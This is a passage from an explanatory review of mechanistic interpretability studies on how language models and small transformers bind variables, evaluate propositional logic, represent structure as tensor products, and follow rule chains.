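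- by the word "pie", to which the model has bound her
- by a pointer that leads directly to the token "Ann"

The positional method worked well near the beginning and end of a list, but became noisy in the middle as the number of statements grew. The models compensated with the other two methods. A causal model combining all three predicted next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

Binding is therefore most likely to fail when a text contains many similar pairs and the relevant one is in the middle. Feng and Steinhardt also found that models have more trouble distinguishing tags that are close together. A symbolic program does not have these weaknesses, since it can match the fiftieth fact in a list of a hundred as easily as the first. The grandparent rule adds another difficulty because Bob belongs to two pairs, as a child in one fact and a parent in the next. The model has to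 find the tag he shares with Ann and get from there to the tag he shares with Cy.

### Propositional reasoning

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which the model must derive a conclusion, not only copy a token or look up an attribute. A typical problem is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is True. The problems cover 11 laws of logic. In two-step problems, the model first has to work out an intermediate value. In one, A and D are true, B is false, C is defined as "A and B", and the model must give the value of "C or D". The model must answer without writing out any steps.

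Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With the facts stated first, both Qwen3 models were right about 87 per cent of the time, Llama 64 per cent and Mistral 65 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Changing the order of the premises makes no difference in logic, but putting the facts after the expression lowered Qwen3's accuracy to about 74 per cent. The effect on Qwen3-14B varied widely between laws:

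| Law | Example | Facts first | Facts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | ¬A or ¬B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Commutative | A and B | 98.1 | 94.4 |
| Associative | (A and B) and C | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| Excluded middle | A or ¬A | 86.1 | 51.4 |
| Contradiction | A and ¬A | 54.1 | 48.1 |

"A and ¬A" is false whatever A is, so a system that applied the definitions of "and" and "not" to every formula would evaluate it as easily as the others. Qwen3-14B did little better than guessing on problems with this law. It may have learned to handle common forms of expression without a general procedure for evaluating all of them.

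Chen and colleagues studied how the models reach correct answers by replacing the activations of one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers, and the query in late layers. This order remained when the facts came last in the prompt, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

Chen and colleagues then changed one fact so that the answer flipped, and restored activations from the original prompt one token at a time. The information affecting the answer was concentrated at a few tokens, such as the truth value at the end of a fact and the last token of the expression. In middle layers, some of the effect moved from the stated truth value to a reference to the variable. They interpret this as a lookup that binds the variable to its value, similar to binding identifiers. They call the lookup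 universal among their models, but it was clearest in Qwen3, weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

Some attention heads perform the lookup by attending from the expression or query back to the words "True" and "False". When the facts came first, disabling the top 16 of these heads in Qwen3-14B reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.37. Disabling 16 heads with no assigned role increased it by 0.03. The roles were much less distinct in the weaker models. In Mistral, disabling heads with no assigned role also did serious damage.

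An earlier study, *A Implies B* (2024), found comparable groups of heads in Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models. According to Chen and colleagues, these heads find the relevant rule, move information, process it and choose the answer. However, the study covered only one-step problems with implications.

The evidence covers only correct answers, because Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the model answered both the original and the altered prompt correctly. These made up about three-quarters of the pairs for Qwen3 when the facts came first, but only 35 per cent for Mistral. Random guessing would get both right in a quarter of cases, so some of Mistral's successes were probably luck.

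The experiments trace how truth values move through the model, but do not identify the component that applies "and" or "not". Chen and colleagues identified the layers at which the feed-forward networks matter, but did not establish whether those networks carry out the logical operations. The study provides some evidence of variable binding, since the letters were assigned at random, and of sensitivity to the structure of an expression. It does not show that the model applies a rule regardless of content, and the derivations have at most two steps.

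### Replacing an intermediate conclusion

A model might solve a two-step problem without ever deriving the intermediate value. In the example with C and D, D is true, so "C or D" is true and C makes no difference. Even when C matters, the model could have learned to map a whole pattern of facts and operators directly to an answer. Chen and colleagues did not replace the intermediate value on its own, which would be the direct test. Two prompts could be used for it:

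- Source: A is True, B is False, C is A or B, D is False. C and D is *False*.
- Target: A is True, B is False, C is A and B, D is True. C and D is *False*.

C is true in the source prompt and false in the target prompt. Copying only C into the target should change the answer to True, because C and D would then both be true there. Neither original prompt has this answer, so copying a finished answer could not produce it. Copying A and B could not produce it either, because they have the same values in both prompts.

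In a test of this kind on recalled facts, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These, together with features representing the request for a capital, activated features that lead to the output "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model produced this intermediate conclusion itself.

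The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento". Features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire led to "Constantinople". The second step therefore takes the state as input and works with other values, even some that aren't states, although a few of these needed stronger activation.

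The features for Dallas also had a direct effect on the output "Austin" that bypassed the two steps, as one would expect if the model had partly memorised that the two cities go together. A symbolic program has no such second route. The route can hide a failure of the reasoning when the association gives the right answer, and it can cause an error when the association is wrong, for instance if a text states that Dallas has been moved to another state.

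A model can therefore contain intermediate conclusions, and replacing them can change its answer as the two-step account predicts. Similarly, in the months experiment, copying in the sum 14 from an ordinary addition led Llama to answer "February". *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) also reports that models combine concepts step by step when they must infer those concepts from a few abbreviated examples.

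The Dallas example meets the requirement that the result of one step can serve as the input to the next, though only for a chain of two steps. It is weaker evidence of rules, because "the capital of" is a table of stored facts, like the antonyms, and the model could not name the capital of an invented state unless the text supplied it. The example also does not show that the model can derive a conclusion from premises it has just read.

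### From three tokens to a proof

Applying an identity rule is much simpler than carrying out a step in a proof. The answer to an ABA problem is one of two tokens already in the unfinished example, and the model applies one rule once. A prover has to choose among many rules, select premises, and keep the result for later steps.

In logic, a variable can also stand for a whole expression. For example, the rule "from X and Y, infer X" applies to "(P or Q) and R", where X is "P or Q". In the ABA task, every value is a single token, which a retrieval head can copy in one operation. To use a longer expression, a model would have to copy its tokens one by one in the right order, or compress them into a vector that preserves their structure. Yang and colleagues' method could test this with examples such as "(p or q) ^ r ^ (p or q)". If the three stages still worked, a variable would point to a structured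 expression instead of a single token.

The models in the propositional study already have difficulty chaining steps. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 93 per cent on one-step problems to 83 per cent on two-step ones. When the facts came last, it fell from 88 to 62 per cent.

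## Replacing a model's representations with a symbolic formula

The experiments above replaced only part of a model's activations. McCoy and colleagues replace all the activations that represent an input with vectors from a tensor product representation, a formula that multiplies each filler by its role and adds up the results. If the model still answers correctly, the formula has captured the structure that the answers depend on.

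### Fitting the formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER and introduce it with a small recurrent network, which reads a list one letter at a time. They trained it to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list into one vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the decoder, writes the answer using only that vector, which must therefore record which letters occurred and in what order. The method has four steps:

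1. Choose the fillers and roles. Here the fillers are the letters. The roles might be positions counted from the left, positions counted from the right, or both together.
2. Fit the formula. For Q M Z it gives W × (Q ⊗ first + M ⊗ second + Z ⊗ third) + b, where ⊗ stands for multiplying a filler by a role. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the vector b until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. The network itself does not change.
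3. Give the decoder the formula's vector instead of the encoder's, for lists that played no part in the fitting.
4. Count how often the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

The formula includes W because a network may store the same structure in a different arrangement. W can rotate and stretch the products, and here it also compresses them from 400 numbers to 64.

The fit can easily fail. If the roles are positions from the left, then changing the first letter from Q to V must shift the vector by the same amount in every list:

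code(V M Z) − code(Q M Z) = code(V S) − code(Q S)

Nothing in the network's design guarantees that such equations hold, and a formula with these roles worked badly for the reversing network. Roles based on position from the right worked much better, which makes sense because the last letter comes first in the answer. When the roles combined both positions, the decoder got at least 99.98 per cent of lists right in each of ten trained copies. A formula that gave every letter the same role, and so recorded only which letters occurred, did badly.

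McCoy and colleagues repeated this with four types of network, including two kinds of transformer, and three tasks: copying a list of letters, reversing it, and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With the combined positions, average accuracy was 97.3 per cent in one of the twelve cases and above 99 per cent in the others. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter. The formula without positions worked reasonably well for these networks too, so networks seem to rely on a code for order mainly when their task requires one.

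### Sentences stored at a full stop

A language model computes a separate vector for each token at each layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. The full stop is a reasonable place to look for one, since it is the first position that can attend to the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues examined five layers in each of seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, Llama-3.1-8b and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences with features such as relative clauses and passives.

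These models have no component that reconstructs a sentence from the activation at its full stop, so the researchers trained a decoder to do this. Counting only exact copies, the decoder reproduced all the simple sentences, typically more than 85 per cent of the lists, and typically more than half of the complex sentences. They then gave the same decoder the formula's vectors. When the formula used roles for subject, verb and object, the decoder again reproduced every simple sentence. When the formula used positions counted from both ends, the decoder reproduced lists about as well as before and complex sentences better.

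For complex sentences, roles based on grammar worked worse than word positions, even when the researchers trained new decoders to write a grammatical analysis. The full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order. These decoders are not part of the language models, so the results show that the activations contain the structure, but not that the models use it.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

The next experiment had no separate decoder. GPT-OSS-20b had to solve problems of six kinds:

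| Task | Example of a problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | Two Python functions, two lists of letters, and a call such as change(y) | The resulting list |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
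| Questions | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

GPT-OSS answered each prompt without a chain of thought. McCoy and colleagues kept its activations for the instructions and worked examples, which are the same in every prompt of a task. They replaced the activations for the problem itself with the formula's version, at every token and in every layer, so the model had to answer from that version. With the best roles, its accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its normal accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the rest.

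The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter of the list x". The formula also worked better when each token's vector included that token and all earlier ones. Each role then combines the position of the included word with the position of the token whose vector includes it. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" includes "spy" in the role "subject noun, at the object noun". Unlike with binding identifiers, a single vector holds several items and their roles.

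### Moving "clever" from the object to the subject

If an activation is a sum of filler–role pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the others alone. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The spy helped the clever poet" into the present tense. To make "clever" describe the spy instead, the researchers subtract one pair and add another:

edited activation = activation − W(clever ⊗ object adjective) + W(clever ⊗ subject adjective)

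As a small example, take the activation at the full stop, and assume that W leaves its input unchanged. Let "clever" be (3, 1), the object-adjective role (0, 1) and the subject-adjective role (1, 0):

clever as object adjective = (0, 0 | 3, 1)

clever as subject adjective = (3, 1 | 0, 0)

If the activation is (5, 2 | 4, 6), the edit turns it into (8, 3 | 1, 5). The edit leaves the contributions of "spy", "helped" and "poet" unchanged, and b doesn't affect the edit because it is the same before and after. In GPT-OSS, each product has 100 × 50 numbers, which W converts into the 2,880 numbers of an activation, so the edit slightly changes the whole activation instead of one part of it.

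Other tokens need editing too. For instance, "helped" comes after "clever" in the new sentence, so its vector should now include the adjective. The researchers make these changes in every layer, using the vectors they fitted for that layer. If the edit works, GPT-OSS writes "The clever spy helps the poet", even though its prompt still contains the original sentence. In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0 per cent of the time.

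McCoy and colleagues tested 31 kinds of edit on 100 examples each, with an average accuracy of 90.3 per cent. Edits such as replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Moving a letter from one Python list to another worked 95.0 per cent of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2 per cent of the time. Unlike activation patching, these edits don't require running the model on another input.

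Moving a word changes its place in the sequence as well as its grammatical role. To separate the two, the researchers used pairs of edits such as these, both of which move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

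If the edits changed only word order, each would work on the other's sentence. In sentences with prepositional phrases, the matching edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time and the other edit at most 7 per cent. In sentences with relative clauses, the other edit worked up to 61 per cent of the time, so the edits separated grammar from word order less cleanly.

The researchers also tried editing activations only at the word being replaced or moved. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS appears to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and its role partly at other tokens.

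### Pairs that the formula has not seen

If its vectors are long enough, the formula could fit a model's activations by learning an unrelated vector for every letter-position pair, without describing any systematic binding. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs during fitting, such as C in third place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the formula can predict the missing vector from C in other places and other letters in third place. It can't do this if each pair has an unrelated vector, because the other pairs then give no information about the missing one.

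Suppose the test list is A M C D Q W, and the formula's training data never had A first, C third or D fourth. Without systematic binding, the formula can at best place M, Q and W correctly and arrange the other three letters at random. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. With n unseen letter-position pairs, the baseline is 1/n!, which is 50 per cent for two pairs and less than 1 per cent for five.

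The researchers checked this reasoning on two networks whose encoders they had designed, one with tensor products and one with a random vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks on familiar pairs, but only the network with tensor products on unseen pairs.

Almost all the trained networks passed the test. For activations at full stops, accuracy with five unseen pairs was between 86 and 90 per cent in the three models that the researchers used to tune the method. For GPT-OSS, the tuning results with two unseen pairs were as follows, in per cent:

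| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | 43 |
| Syllogisms | 79 | 94 |
| Code execution | 93 | 100 |
| Passive | 100 | 100 |
| Tense | 100 | 100 |
| Questions | 100 | 100 |

The penalty discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs for its filler and role vectors, which makes it harder for the formula to learn each pair separately. The penalty was needed at full stops, where accuracy without it was 0 per cent. On separate test pairs, GPT-OSS again did clearly better than the baseline in every task except arithmetic.

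In the table, arithmetic is below the 50 per cent baseline even with the penalty. McCoy and colleagues point out that noise could cause a failure even if the binding is systematic, so this result leaves open whether GPT-OSS uses the same code for 7 in all three places of an expression.

The researchers withheld these pairs only from the formula. The models had already learned from ordinary text, where common words occur in many roles. The test therefore shows how a model represents combinations, but not whether it can use a known word in a role that word never had in its training text.

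### Why the formula was easier to read than the model

The decoder for complex sentences reproduced 71 per cent of them from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer. Oddly, it reproduced 96 per cent from the formula's vectors, although it had been trained only on real activations.

McCoy and colleagues explain this by saying that the activations have an imprecise symbolic structure. For example, "poet" as an object might add roughly the same vector in every sentence. The decoder learns to recognise what these vectors have in common. Fitting the formula averages out much of the variation between them, so the formula gives the common part more exactly than the model does.

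They see this as evidence for limitivism, since the model approximates a symbol system that the formula realises precisely. They interpret the 90.3 per cent average for the edits the same way. The edits usually work, which counts against the eliminative view that symbols are only a loose summary. But if the model contained an exact symbol system that matched the formula, the edits should nearly always work.

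Part of the decoder's improvement may simply come from restoring missing words. The researchers compute the formula's vector from the sentence itself, so it includes every word. The model's activation at the full stop may have lost some of them, because a language model doesn't have to store the whole sentence there to predict the next token. The decoder must still have learned to use the formula's structure, but the gap between 71 and 96 per cent does not measure how far the model falls short of being symbolic.

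An implementationalist could also blame the failed edits on the formula. If the researchers chose slightly wrong roles, their edits would sometimes fail even in a perfect symbol system. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the unedited GPT-OSS makes more mistakes on inputs whose activations deviate more from the formula. Limitivism predicts that it should, if the deviations are errors. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some deviations may instead be useful, for example because they let a model combine exact structure with the statistical regularities of language.

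### What the formula assumes and leaves out

The researchers choose the roles, which may make a good fit easier to find. McCoy and colleagues did this deliberately, because it is easier to study how a network represents structure when you know what structure to expect. An earlier version of the method learned the roles automatically. McCoy and colleagues also show that more roles do not guarantee a better fit. In the letter networks, identifying each letter by its neighbours takes 729 roles, but it worked less well than the 21 combined positions. The comparison is less clear for GPT-OSS, where the task-specific scheme had more roles than the position-based one in five of the six tasks (3,771 against 1,329 for code). In the sixth task, syllogisms, it had fewer roles and still worked better.

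The task-specific roles also build in part of the answer to how the model interprets its input. A parsing program written by the researchers labels "clever" as the object's adjective before the formula is applied. Labels that the activations don't reflect would barely improve the formula's fit, so the good fit suggests that GPT-OSS makes similar distinctions. But the formula doesn't explain how the model determines which noun "clever" modifies.

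The formula may also include information that the model does not represent. If a model records positions only from the left, a formula with positions from both ends can still fit it perfectly by ignoring the positions from the right. A successful replacement therefore shows that the formula includes what the answers depend on, but not that the model represents everything in the formula. The researchers would have to remove parts of the formula until accuracy fell to find out what the model represents. They did not do this because they aimed to show that some formula of this type fits.

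Several other vector codes would fit equally well. The formula can reproduce all the major vector symbolic architectures with suitable choices of W and the filler and role vectors. It can also reproduce the matrix scheme Ax + By if the two roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and W is A and B side by side. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that the models use some member of this family.

The largest gap is that the arithmetic formula describes the numbers the model multiplies but not the rule for multiplying them. Each number makes a fixed contribution that depends on its role, and the vector is the sum of these contributions, so no direction in it can have a strength that always equals the product of two numbers. If the strengths for 1 × 1, 1 × 2 and 2 × 1 are 1, 2 and 2, the strength for 2 × 2 has to be 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, when it should be 4. If GPT-OSS computes −6 × 3 as a separate step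 in 7 + −6 × 3, it must therefore do so after the replaced tokens, as it writes the answer.

McCoy and colleagues leave to future research how models build these vectors and how later components process them. They compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without studying how feathers grow. They also note that most networks have no component that computes tensor products.

### Deriving other methods from the formula

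In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue that the same formula explains why several standard interpretability methods work. They used sentences such as "The actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In three models designed to produce sentence vectors, the formula explained at least 90 per cent of the variation. In three language models, including GPT-OSS, it explained 64 to 74 per cent of the variation at the final full stop.

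They then calculated interpretability tools from the fitted formula instead of training them. A probe for the subject, for example, applies the reading vector for the subject role and compares the result with the vectors for the 77 occupations. In Qwen3-8B, the calculated probes were at least 98.3 per cent accurate, close to the trained ones. In the sentence model ModernBERT, the calculated probe for the subject scored 89.6 per cent, against 99.3 per cent for the trained probe. Zhang and McCoy also built sparse autoencoders with one entry for each word-role pair. These distinguished sentences with a given pair from those without it about as well as autoencoders trained to find the pairs.

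For activation patching, they used prompts in which the model had to name the subject of an earlier sentence. Changing "actor" to "linguist" should alter the activation by

W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

Adding this difference had almost the same effect as copying the activation from a run with the other word. The two methods' results correlated above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three language models.

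The formula derives both "actor as subject" and "actor as object" from one vector for "actor", whereas a sparse autoencoder may list them as separate directions. However, the two studies share an author, and this one used only sentences that follow a single pattern. The formula also leaves at least a quarter of the variation in the language models' activations unexplained.

### Structured representations without systematic behaviour

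Networks often fail on new combinations of words and roles, which is puzzling if they combine the two so systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, who trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had occurred only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes on sentences where it was an object.

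McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce systematic vectors only for the combinations it includes. They illustrate this with word2vec, whose vectors reportedly satisfy

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Word2vec is a lookup table, so only training can move the vector for "queen" to where this equation holds. If the training text never contained "queen", its vector would stay where it started, even if the equation correctly predicted where it should be.

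A network might similarly have vectors for "hedgehog" as a subject and for "dog" in both roles that fit the formula perfectly, but fail to produce the right vector for "hedgehog" as an object, even though a researcher could calculate it from the formula. McCoy and colleagues raise this possibility but have not tested it in the networks they studied, which are more complex than a lookup table. Testing it directly requires controlling a network's training data, so that researchers know which combinations of word and role the network has never encountered.

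## Small networks trained from scratch on rule tasks

Researchers train small networks on artificial sequences so that they can control exactly what the networks learn from. They leave chosen combinations out of the training data. They can also let a simple statistic predict the answer throughout training, then test the network on sequences where it doesn't. A network that learned the statistic instead of the rule will fail this test.

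### Leaving gaps in the training data

The two-layer transformer in *Assign and Add* solves problems such as "b = 17, 14 + b", where the answer is 31. In training, the variables a and b never came first in a sum, but the network still got 99.6 per cent of problems such as "b + 14" right. Attention retrieves the number assigned to b before the feed-forward network adds, so the feed-forward network receives nearly the same input for b + 14 as for 17 + 14 and doesn't have to learn anything about b. But to handle sums of two variables, the transformer needed about one such sum in its training data for every five sums of plain numbers.

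Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, hid part of the rule itself from the network. The task is to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, from the previous row. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1. Gray hid one of the rule's eight cases by ignoring the network's errors during training wherever that case occurred. If the hidden case is 111, a system that goes by similarity gets it wrong, because the correct value is 1 but the most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. The network could learn the hidden value only indirectly, by predicting four rows in succession, each from its own prediction of the row before. A wrong value for 111 then caused errors in later rows, at cells where errors were counted.

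Some networks recovered the missing case perfectly, which refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. But success depended on the random starting weights and the length of training. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on cases that had failed at first.

### Swapping roles inside the network

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Zixuan Li and Taylor Webb varied the training data to see when a network develops variables. Each prompt contained one complete example of the ABA or ABB rule. For instance, the answer to "tok4 tok9 tok4 tok7 tok2" is "tok7", because the first three tokens follow ABA. Most of their networks had the same design as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and about 90 million parameters.

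Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token, whose role depends on the rule, over 1,000 prompts for each rule. To swap the role in a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation at every layer:

new activation = activation − average for ABA + average for ABB

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network, after the swap, gives the answer the opposite rule requires. In the example above, a flip would change "tok7" to "tok2". The averages come from many tokens, so the swap can work only if the network represents the role in much the same way no matter which token fills it.

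More diverse training data raised the flip rate in four experiments:

| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate (%) | More diverse | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Tokens tied to one role | all | near 0 | none | 98 |
| Vocabulary size | 50 | 0 | 500 or more | near 100 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |

Networks trained on very few prompts memorised them and failed on new ones. The experiment that tied tokens to roles is more informative, because all the networks did well on new prompts like those they were trained on. When every token was tied to a role, half the vocabulary served only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then recognise ABA by which half the third token came from, without comparing it with the other two tokens.

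Li and Webb exchanged the two halves in the test to expose this shortcut. With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained without ties between tokens and roles still did well, while those trained with every token tied to a role failed. With a larger vocabulary, networks passed this test regardless of how many tokens had been tied to roles. The flip rates in this experiment also come from prompts with exchanged halves. A rate near zero therefore shows only that the swap didn't produce the opposite rule's answer, and the swap may still have had an effect.

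Some of the increase from 5 to 95 per cent could be due to longer training examples rather than the larger number of rules. The two rules were ABA and ABB, while the ten were longer patterns such as ABCBA and AABAB.

### From a statistical solution to a rule

Li and Webb usually measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate was close to zero then but rose sharply much later in training, while accuracy barely changed. They compare this to grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only after much more training. But these networks could already handle new prompts before the flip rate rose, so the change in mechanism could not be seen from their accuracy.

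A much smaller network, with two layers and half a million parameters, did not go through the early phase. With a vocabulary of 50, its flip rate was already 96 per cent when its accuracy converged. The larger network learned the task sooner, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise as its accuracy did. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

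A low flip rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because the network might still represent the rule elsewhere or in a form that averaging destroys. A low rate shows only that one average vector at the third token does not control the rule. The failures on exchanged roles support Li and Webb's interpretation for the networks trained on tied tokens, because those networks also behaved as if they relied on token identity.

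The networks also reproduced only part of the three-stage circuit found in large models. They had symbol abstraction heads, which identify the role of the third token, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads to apply the rule. Instead, the last position held the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for A and one for B. Later layers rotated these subspaces under one rule but not the other, which put the correct token where the output step reads it.

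Li and Webb checked this by training probes on prompts with one rule and testing them on prompts with the other. The probes perfectly identified a token's role in the first five layers and the correct answer from the eighth layer on. Li and Webb suspect that networks need more varied rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the two missing stages, but they haven't tested this.

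### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also removed, one at a time, several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling variables. Flip rates stayed at 100 per cent when each position had its own feed-forward weights, and when queries, keys and values shared one set of weights. The rate was about 90 per cent when a small learned network replaced the comparison of queries and keys. A multilayer perceptron with no attention reached 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy.

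Li and Webb's perceptron trained on five million prompts made from 10,000 tokens, so it must have seen practically every token many times. Its success shows that it can apply the rule to new combinations of familiar tokens, but not that it can apply it to a word it has never encountered, like "glork". The result therefore doesn't refute Marcus's argument that such networks can't extend a rule to new values. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that multilayer perceptrons trained by the standard method can't distinguish between sequences of tokens that never occurred in training, although suitable weights exist. It also proves that transformers can learn to generalise to such tokens. Li and Webb don't know how their perceptron implements the rule.

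A similar pattern appeared in a task that links entities to attributes, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Swapping the tags that link each entity to its attribute worked 100 per cent of the time in both a transformer and a perceptron. Tying every token to one role lowered this to 44 per cent in the transformer.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also found that, in a task with random sequences, the diversity of the training data determines whether a transformer memorises or generalises. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training on images led a model to find items by content instead of position, which made it more reliable on unfamiliar cases.

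### Tokens without a fixed meaning

Networks trained on ordinary arithmetic tend to represent numbers as points on circles, which is possible because each number token always means the same thing. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses letters whose meanings change from one sequence to the next. Each sequence lists facts such as "dc = c" and "kb = i", where the letters stand for elements of a group, a set with an operation that resembles addition or multiplication. The network has to infer the letters' meanings from these facts.

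The resulting four-layer transformer learned rules instead of circles. It can infer from "dc = c" that d is the identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, so "dp" equals p. One attention head raises the scores of both letters in the question, d and p, and another lowers the score of the letter already known to be the identity. The network also excludes the known answer to dq when answering dp, because in a group the two must differ if p and q differ.

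The network was nearly perfect on eight-element groups left out of its training. On questions designed to need only one rule, it scored at least 99 per cent for the identity rule and 92 to 97 per cent for exclusion. It scored only about 60 per cent on questions that required it to chain several facts, for example by using the result of one product in the next, and it learned to answer these questions last. A network can therefore learn to treat letters as variables and still have difficulty with even a short derivation.

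### Following chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied longer chains. Their programs have 16 lines of assignments and then ask for the value of one variable. A shortened example is

b = 8, d = 3, q = b, z = q, and then a query for z

The answer is 8, which takes three links to find. The actual programs require up to four links and contain other chains as distractors. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 of them, and its accuracy rose in three phases:

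1. At about 12 per cent, the network had learned only that the answer is a digit.
2. At about 56 per cent, it mostly gave the number on the first or second line. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program.
3. In the last phase it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent.

Five other runs with different starting weights went through the same phases. Wu and colleagues traced how the trained network finds an answer by changing the number at the start of a chain and copying activations from the changed run into the original one. In the example, the value 8 first affects the answer from its own line, then from the "b" in "q = b", then from the "q" in "z = q", and finally from the query. Most of this movement happens between the sixth and tenth layers.

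Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. Each line stores a variable's name and value in different subspaces, and attention heads use the name to find the value. Swapping only the number subspace between programs changed the answer as expected 92 per cent of the time, and swapping only the name subspace did so 87 per cent of the time. One head took part in both the second and third links, so the network reuses some of its components, as a program reuses a rule. Probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31 per cent of the assigned values, so the network doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables in one place.

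When the answer is on the first line, the network still mostly uses its first shortcut, copying the number from there straight to the end in an early layer. It learned to override the similar shortcut for the second line by following the chain. The remaining shortcut doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary test programs, but it does when their length changes. The network handled programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer was on a later line, but accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines if it was on the first.

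The network also followed chains of up to 13 links when the answer was not on the first two lines, although its training included at most four. This is good evidence that it learned a general procedure, but the interventions do not show how that procedure works. Even in programs with four links, Wu and colleagues could not trace the number past the second link. A network that followed one link per layer would also need more than 12 layers to follow 13 links.

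### Searching a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find paths through trees. A depth limit is easier to see in this network. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node tree in random order, and names the root and a goal at the end of one branch. The network must write the path from the root to the goal. At a fork, it has to determine which branch leads to the goal before it writes the next node, so it must look several steps ahead in a single pass.

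The network has six layers with one attention head each. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Its main method is backward chaining, a standard technique in symbolic AI that starts from the goal and works back. The first layer copies each parent's name to the position of its child. Each later layer can then climb one level by looking up the parent of the node it has reached. The network thus repeats the lookup that the grandparent rule needs.

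With six layers, the network can climb at most five levels this way. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing each head's output with the same head's output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. For paths within the limit, the network performed almost as well as before.

For longer paths, the network also starts climbing from other nodes and stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. It can then join these to the path from the goal. If this is still not enough, it makes an informed guess by favouring children of the current node that have children of their own, since a node without children can't be on the way to a distant goal. A symbolic program would repeat the same step until it reached the root, but this network switches to less reliable methods when it runs out of layers.

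Writing out intermediate steps could remove the limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, a 2025 follow-up, studies the same task in a one-layer transformer. The network first writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it, so a longer output replaces additional layers.

### Counting with and without a counter

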